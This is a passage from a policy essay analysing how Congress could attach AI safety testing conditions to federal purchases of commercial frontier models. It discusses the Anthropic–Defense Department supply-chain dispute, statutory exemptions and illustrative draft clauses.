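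The developer writes its own framework, and a company that can be penalized for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a similar charge by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic supplemented its safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. The defense has some merit, because a rigid promise about tests can become useless when the models change. But a purchasing condition tied to such a document would bind a developer only to what it had chosen to write. A cautious company with a detailed framework could also run a greater risk of being caught in a breach than a careless one with a vague framework.

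### If the best models fail

Agencies that gave up Kaspersky's software could choose among many other antivirus programs, but only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell models at or near the frontier. METR's review suggests that if Congress had required developers to rule out misalignment confidently, Anthropic would have failed in the summer of 2026. Its competitors would probably have failed too, leaving agencies with no frontier models.

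The loss could make the government less safe. An agency that defends federal networks would have to use weaker models to find flaws in its software, while criminals and foreign spies used the best models they could get. The developers would keep selling the same models to everyone else. Their federal revenue may also be too small to change their plans. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Defense Department was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), while Gyges describes the company as a trillion-dollar business. Such a company might well prefer to lose the sale, as regulators expected some sellers to do under Part B.

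Congress could avoid leaving agencies without a supplier by copying the Section 508 rule that an agency buys the product that best meets the standards when none fully meets them. Sellers would then face less pressure to comply, as they do with accessibility.

This rule might work worse for AI than for accessibility. It pressures sellers only if the agency buys from one and rejects the others, but the Defense Department has been ordered to bring in advanced models from several vendors. If it buys from every leading developer, even the least careful gets a contract. The agency also has to rank the models. It can compare the number of screen-reader defects in three programs, but it has no similar way to compare three companies' arguments that their models are unlikely to be misaligned.

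Modest conditions would cause fewer of these difficulties. Every leading developer could publish a safety framework, report incidents to its federal customers and protect its model weights to a stated standard. An agency could refuse to buy from a developer that did not, because it could still buy from the others. The small number of sellers is therefore a strong objection to requiring proof that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to conditions that several developers can meet.

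### An agency that wants fewer restrictions

The Kaspersky ban suited the executive branch, which had already ordered the software off civilian networks. AI safety conditions lack that advantage under the current administration. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cyber defense that rejected a licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. In July the Defense Department suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification program for contractors and began a review meant to reduce the compliance burden.

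In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department wanted to remove restrictions that the seller wanted to keep. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused on February 26.

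On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. It had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports. Under her ruling the department could stop buying Claude, but could not punish the company for refusing its terms, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
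- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. This ruling left in place the restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for the department's work.

The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), the 2018 law behind the order against Acronis. The department used a different part of the law, which lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without a recommendation from the interagency council. The department also skipped advance notice, which the law allows in urgent cases.

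On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

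The department might still readily accept some safety conditions, such as those on security and reliability. Anthropic's terms limited what the customer could do with the model, whereas a testing requirement limits what the seller can deliver. Officials who want to use a model for any lawful purpose still have reason to want one that follows orders and that no enemy has tampered with.

But the two kinds of restriction can overlap. If Congress told agencies to buy only from developers that follow their published safety policies, a developer whose policy ruled out autonomous weapons would have to keep that limit to sell to the department, even though the department had rejected it. The department would then have strong reason to read the condition narrowly, seek waivers or favor developers with fewer policies. The dispute has also shown developers that they can lose a customer over a restriction.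 If the panel's ruling stands, the law that lets officials exclude suppliers they distrust can also help them penalize a supplier that insists on limits.

Enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the buying agency. Freshfields describes a steady run of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with defense contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to comply. Those cases involved written security requirements, however, and it would be far harder to prove that a company had knowingly lied about the adequacy of its safety research.

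### The objection that a seller can simply leave

Even a willing executive could enforce a procurement condition only against companies that want federal business. Gyges writes of METR's access to Anthropic that "you cannot simply opt out of legally required oversight". A company can opt out of a procurement condition by not bidding, so the condition would bind developers willing to accept scrutiny, while a reckless developer that sold only to the public would escape it. On this view, Congress should pass a safety law for all developers or leave purchasing alone, because a weak condition could also mislead people into thinking the danger had been dealt with.

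ARI's best answer is that purchasing conditions can be useful before Congress agrees on a general law. Agencies need secure models anyway, and a regulator could later use the methods they develop for checking suppliers. That is a good argument for conditions on security, incident reports and access for assessors, which help the agency even if they change nothing elsewhere. It is a much weaker argument for conditions meant to stop a developer from building a dangerous model, because the developer can build it without the government's money. Anthropic gave up the Defense Department's business rather than accept a term it disliked, and kept selling Claude to the public, as a developer that disliked a safety condition could also do.

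## How to draft an AI safety condition that binds commercial purchases

Suppose Congress wants a condition that several leading developers could meet: before an agency uses a frontier model, an outside assessor must have tested the model and published the findings. A first attempt might read:

> An executive agency may not enter into a contract for a frontier model unless the contractor has had an outside assessor test the model and publish the findings.

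Most commercial purchases could be exempt from this sentence. It has no override clause and no penalty, so the FAR Council would have to exempt them unless it signed a determination. The contractor is also often a distributor that has never trained a model and can't easily get one tested.

The lettered clauses quoted below fix these problems one at a time. They are invented examples, and no member of Congress has proposed them.

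### Naming all four exemption statutes

> (a) Notwithstanding sections 1905, 1906 and 1907 of title 41 and section 3452 of title 10, this section shall be applicable to contracts and subcontracts for the procurement of commercial products, commercial services and commercially available off-the-shelf items, and to contracts and subcontracts in amounts not greater than the simplified acquisition threshold.

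This is clumsy because it has to match the wording of four statutes. If the drafter leaves one out, officials keep some power to exempt purchases:

| Statute left out | What officials could exempt | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 41 U.S.C. 1905 | Small purchases, in most cases those up to $350,000 | A year's subscription for a few hundred employees |
| 41 U.S.C. 1906 | All commercial products and services | Almost any frontier model, however the agency gets it |
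| 41 U.S.C. 1907 | Off-the-shelf goods | An unmodified model that the agency downloads and runs itself |
| 10 U.S.C. 3452 | Commercial contracts, from defense-only clauses | An extra Defense Department clause on test records |

In a law that binds every agency, naming section 3452 of the U.S. Code is mostly a precaution, because the other three references already stop the FAR Council from exempting the Defense Department's purchases. The reference would still help if the department needed its own clause, because section 3452(e) would then require the department to list that clause. In a law that applies only to defense, section 3452 is the reference that matters.

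Naming too few sections has already caused Congress problems. In 2006 it required the Defense Department to buy titanium and other specialty metals from American sources, and applied the rule to commercial items notwithstanding what is now section 1906. When the department planned to exempt off-the-shelf items, three commenters on the 2007 defense rule objected that these are a kind of commercial item, so the override already covered them. The department exempted them anyway. Congress rewrote the clause within months, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, and the later text names both section 1906 and section 1907. It still exempts many off-the-shelf items, but Congress set the limits itself, and metal in basic forms such as bar and sheet remains covered.

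That clause would be a poor template for AI, and so would the one in the Berry Amendment, which makes the department buy American food and clothing. Both override the exemption for "commercial products" but do not mention services. A developer that hosts its own model sells a service, so it could argue that officials were still free to exempt it. The Berry clause in the U.S. Code does cover subcontracts as well as contracts, which is worth copying. It does not name section 1905, but it did not need to, because a separate subsection excludes small purchases.

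Including a penalty also keeps a requirement from being exempted by default, unless the requirement is defense-only, and a fine gives the government something to enforce. But a fine in one section of an act might not prevent a duty in another section from being exempted, because regulators can treat the sections as separate laws. For example, they put only the trafficking law's section on compliance plans on the list of laws that don't apply to off-the-shelf products. The illustration therefore puts an override clause and a fine in the same section, and either should be enough if a court finds fault with the other.

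### Agency, product or company

A condition could bind the company that signs the contract, as Section 889 Part B does, but it would not bind a developer that sells through another company.

The illustration instead puts the duty on the agency, as Section 508 does, and makes it depend on the model, so that it follows the model through any number of sellers:

> (b) An executive agency may not acquire or use a covered model, alone or inside another product or service, unless a public register contains a current testing statement for that model. A covered model is a general-purpose AI model that its developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

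A condition that prohibits "use", as the Kaspersky ban does, would stop an agency from running an untested model even if officials managed to exempt the purchase.

The words "inside another product or service" extend the condition to AI embedded in commercial products. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) excludes from its definition of an AI system "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. Under that definition, an agency could get an untested frontier model through the writing assistant in its office software.

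California's SB 53 uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. The objection is that training methods improve, so next year's model may be as capable as this year's with less computation. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let a Commerce Department official update its thresholds, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). A real version of this provision would need to give an official a similar power.

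### A model sold through a cloud company and a distributor

Suppose the Department of Agriculture wants to use an AI model to summarize crop reports. A laboratory trained the model, a cloud company hosts it, and a distributor with a GSA schedule contract sells the department access.

If Congress copied Part B and barred agencies from contracting with an "entity" that fails to protect its model weights, the distributor could truthfully say it had no weights to protect. The sale would go ahead even if the laboratory guarded the model carelessly, because the department has no contract with the laboratory.

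The reseller rule in section 1906(c)(4) removes the subcontract exemption when a reseller adds no value, but it does not create a duty. If the law applies only to the entity that contracts with the agency, the laboratory still has no duty under that law.

If a law did bind subcontractors, the rule's effect would depend on who sold what to whom. Section 3452 has a narrower version for defense purchases, limited to a "first-tier subcontract", one directly below the prime contract.

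| Who signs with the agency | Subcontracts the government-wide rule protects from exemption | Subcontracts the defense rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor, buying from the laboratory | The laboratory's | The laboratory's |
| The distributor, buying from the cloud company | The cloud company's and, on the plain words, the laboratory's | Only the cloud company's |
| The cloud company | Probably none, because hosting adds value | Probably none |

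The cloud company is the hardest case. It runs the model on its own computers, controls access and handles security, so it would have a strong argument that it adds value. Officials could then exempt its subcontract with the laboratory, unless the law had an override clause.

Congress could fix the "entity" draft by attaching the duty to the model, as clause (b) does. The Department of Agriculture then could not use an untested model, whether it came from the laboratory, the cloud company or the distributor. This is the most reliable fix, but someone still has to tell the department whether the model has passed, and the distributor may not know.

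Alternatively, Congress could require a flow-down, so that the distributor had to bind the cloud company and the cloud company had to bind the laboratory. But a laboratory typically licenses a model to a cloud company for all its customers at once, and nobody can trace that license to one federal order. Section 3452 leaves such agreements out of its definition of a subcontract. Section 1906 of the U.S. Code leaves them out only if they supply "commodities", and it is unclear whether a license to a model is a commodity. A flow-down clause that used either definition might therefore not bind the laboratory. The laboratory might also refuse the clause, and a cloud company with few federal orders would have little reason to insist.

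GSA proposed a variant of this in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The clause would make the contractor responsible for its service provider's compliance, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains. The government would then have a company to hold liable. But a distributor can't inspect the laboratory that developed the model, so it would have to either accept a risk it can't measure or stop selling the model.

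The remaining repair is to get the representation from the developer. OMB used this method for software security from 2022 until January 2026: the company that produced the software attested to its own practices, even if an agency bought the software from someone else. The illustration combines this with the duty defined by the model:

> (c) The developer shall file the testing statement. The statement shall identify the version tested, the assessor and the standard, include the assessor's findings, and describe anything the developer removed from them. If the model's weights are public, anyone who has had the model tested may file. A person who knowingly files a false statement is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

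The laboratory files once, and every seller can rely on the entry. If the entry is false, the laboratory could face liability under the False Claims Act in addition to the fine. The Act also covers a company that causes somebody else to submit a false claim, so it could apply to the laboratory even though the distributor sent the invoice.

A laboratory that doesn't care about federal sales can decline to file. The agency then loses access to the model, and the cloud company and the distributor lose a sale through no fault of their own. Pressure from those two companies might persuade the laboratory to file.

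The sentence on public weights is needed because a developer that has released its weights for anyone to download may have no interest in federal paperwork, or may no longer exist. The company that hosts the model can pay for the test instead.

### The standard, the seller's statement and later versions

> (d) The Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall publish a testing standard and review it every year. The standard shall cover a model's help with biological and cyber attacks, and differences between its behavior in tests and in ordinary use. Each new version applies six months after publication, without an amendment to the FAR.

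The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Giving the job to a technical body follows Section 508, under which the Access Board writes the standards. The condition's last sentence is meant to avoid a long delay like the one that followed the Board's 2017 update.

The strongest objection is that the center answers to the president. An administration that disliked the condition could have the center publish an easy test, and the list of topics in the statute would not prevent that. Congress could adopt a standard from a private body, as the Access Board did for web pages, but AI developers would probably have a lot of influence over that body. I think the center is still the better choice, mainly because Congress can question its officials and cut its budget.

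The center would need more authority than its supporters in Congress have proposed. Lieu's bill would establish it in law and authorize $10 million for it in fiscal year 2027. But the bill would give the center no regulatory authority, and no agency could use the information that companies share with the center to regulate them. If that bill passed first, a developer might argue that agencies could not use its test results against it, so the purchasing condition should state that agencies may rely on those results.

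The center would also need to learn which tests help agencies. GAO found that officials at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases, including lessons about testing terms, because their policies did not require it. A single sentence requiring agencies to report problems to the center would fix this.

> (e) A seller shall identify in its offer, after a reasonable inquiry, each covered model that its product or service uses.

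The seller names the model and doesn't vouch for its safety. This makes the seller's part something of a formality, but the distributor has no evidence about safety to offer. It is also much easier to prove that a seller misstated which model a product uses than that it falsely claimed a model was safe.

> (f) If the developer changes a covered model's weights or safeguards in a way that the standard treats as significant, the testing statement lapses after 60 days unless the developer files a new one. During those 60 days, the developer shall keep the tested version available to agencies.

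Agencies that rent a hosted model often get a new version without asking for it. The condition covers safeguards because a developer can weaken the filter that blocks dangerous requests without changing the model's weights. The U.S. House discussion draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defines an AI model by its parameters. Under such a definition, a change to the filter alone would not produce a new model.

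Requiring outside testing of every new version would delay agencies' access to it. Developers release models many times a year and there are few outside assessors, so agencies could spend much of their time on the previous version. A developer might even keep an old model for the government and sell the new one to everyone else. The condition would then have little influence on the models the public uses, and that influence is one of the main reasons for attaching conditions to commercial purchases. Testing only significant changes would reduce the delay, but somebody has to decide which changes are significant, and small changes in training sometimes have large effects on behavior.

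### Waivers, small purchases and deadlines

> (g) The head of an agency may waive subsection (b) for one model and one stated purpose for up to 180 days, and may renew the waiver once. The agency shall publish the waiver and its reasons within 30 days, and may put classified details in an annex for Congress.

Unlike the waivers that the Director of National Intelligence can grant under Part B, these must end, and the public would see them.

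The publication rule resembles one for autonomous weapons in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the Defense Department must notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving its policy on those weapons, with its reasons and the expected duration. They recommend a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts that duration, because it can otherwise continue for years without attention. A hard limit of 360 days makes that notice unnecessary.

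A hard limit on waivers could also weaken federal cyber defense. If no frontier model passed the test, an agency defending federal networks would eventually have to switch to a weaker one, perhaps in the middle of an attack. Congress could extend the waiver, but it seldom acts quickly. Without a limit, though, agencies could waive the condition for all the leading models and renew the waivers indefinitely, so the condition would have no practical effect. I would keep the limit and accept the risk, since the developer can end the problem at any time by having the model tested.

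> (h) "Acquire" includes small purchases, free trials, and grants, other transactions and other agreements outside the FAR. Subsection (b) does not apply to testing or evaluating a model.

Price is a bad guide to how much an agency depends on a model. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer federal agencies a year's access for $1. An employee with a government charge card can't search a product for hidden code, but can look up a model in a public register in a minute if they know which model the product uses.

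Including other transactions is more controversial. A prototype under such an agreement may depend on a model that no outsider has tested yet. The exception for evaluation applies while the Defense Department is trying the model out and ends once soldiers depend on it, which seems the right point for the condition to begin. If Congress left these agreements out, the department could move its largest AI purchases into them, as it did with OpenAI's 2025 award.

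The evaluation exception is also necessary because the center could not otherwise lawfully use a model in order to test it.

> (i) This section takes effect one year after enactment, whether or not regulators have issued a rule, and expires six years after enactment. Until the center publishes a standard, a developer may file a statement based on the tests in its own published safety framework.

Section 1513 shows why a fallback matters. Congress set no deadline for the section's security requirements, and no proposed clause has appeared. An earlier Senate bill, the 2024 *PREPARED for AI Act*, would have given the FAR Council one year to review the FAR and update it "as needed" for AI purchases. A substitute text from Senator Gary Peters allowed 15 months and kept "as needed", so the Council could have met either deadline by arguing that little or nothing was needed.

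Under the fallback in clause (i), officials who prefer weak tests can decline to publish a standard, leaving developers to set their own tests for as long as the law lasts. But if the law instead banned every model until the center published one, the center's delay would hurt agencies. The fallback at least puts the developer's tests on the public register, where outsiders can criticize them.

The provision has an expiry date because testing methods will change. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that prescriptive rules on autonomous weapons expire after one to two years, but this provision would take a year just to start.

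### Bills that would attach AI duties to federal purchases

Since 2025, members of Congress have offered several proposals that would attach testing, risk-management or similar duties to federal AI purchases. Two of the most relevant, Lieu's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) and Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), were amendments to the annual defense bill. Neither mentions commercial products or names any of the four exemption statutes.

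| Proposal | What it would apply to | Would it bind purchases of a commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu's 2025 amendment | AI systems "used or operated by an agency or by a contractor" on its behalf | Yes, through the agency's own duty |
| Bynum's 2026 amendment | Defense contracts for "goods or services that utilize artificial intelligence" | Partly; the Defense Department could leave out the contract clause |
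| FAIR Act (H.R. 5315) | Federal purchases of large language models | Only with a determination, unless the text has an override clause or a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers, whoever their customers are | Yes, because it is not a procurement law |

Lieu's amendment would direct NIST to write minimum requirements for managing AI risks. The Commerce Department could then use an existing law on federal computer standards to issue the requirements that were ready. That law is also the basis for federal encryption standards, which many commercial sellers meet because agencies need validated products. A frontier model that an agency uses would clearly count as an AI system "used" by an agency, so the standards could influence commercial purchases without a determination, much as Section 508 does.

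The testing part of the amendment is weaker. NIST would develop standards for testing "artificial intelligence acquisitions", but no agency would have to apply them. NIST would have to bring experts together and write the standards within 90 days of completing a study, but the study has no deadline and depends on funding. The requirements for AI systems also exclude national security systems, which leaves out many of the most dangerous uses.

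A similar plan is now a separate bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (Lieu, Nunn and Beyer, 2026), introduced on May 14. According to its official title, the bill would require agencies to use NIST's risk framework. According to Steptoe's summary, it also includes standards for contractors' use of AI and a review of voluntary standards for AI acquisitions. The bill had not advanced by early August.

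Bynum's amendment would be tougher on sellers. The Defense Department could not award, renew or extend a contract unless "the contractor" had submitted a machine-readable list of the AI system's components. The list would include each model's name, version, supplier and lineage, the origin of its training data, its safety filters and the hardware it runs on. The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

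The ban on awarding contracts would bind the department directly. The duty to deliver updates would need a contract clause, and section 3452 would not require the department to put that clause on its commercial lists. Bynum could reply that the amendment orders the department to revise its rules and makes no exception for commercial sellers. This is the same unresolved argument as the one over section 1513. The reseller problem is also acute under the amendment, because the distributor in the crop-report example would have to describe training data that only the laboratory has seen, and a laboratory that keeps its data secret could decline to help. Requiring the developer to supply the list would fix this, and adding the override clause would settle the argument about commercial contracts.

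A penalty would no longer be enough to ensure that a defense-only bill covers commercial purchases. Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill on the Defense Department's purchases of cloud services and AI models would restrict the use of government data to train commercial models and includes penalties, according to Congress.wiki's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025). Those penalties would have been enough when Warren introduced the bill in May 2025, but Congress rewrote section 3452 that December, so the bill would now need an override clause to ensure that coverage.

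The FRONTIER Act would avoid all of this. According to Steptoe's summary, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register with the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest would also need a licensed outside organization to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. These duties would apply even if a developer never sold anything to an agency, so the 1994 exemption would be irrelevant. A purchasing condition could then be a single sentence allowing agencies to use only models from developers that comply with the act.

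Whether a condition reaches commercial purchases depends heavily on whether the executive branch wants it, as the FAIR Act shows. In Steptoe's summary, the Act would forbid agencies to buy language models that developers had not built in line with "unbiased AI principles", such as historical accuracy. Because the condition applies to how the model was developed, a distributor could not avoid it. As a procurement law, the Act would need a determination, an override clause or a penalty to be sure to cover commercial purchases. But OMB has already imposed something close to it. In December 2025 it told agencies to require vendors of language models to supply enough information to show compliance with two such principles, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). An OMB memo is not a law enacted by Congress, so the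 default exemption does not cover it and nobody had to sign a determination, but a later administration could withdraw it just as easily.
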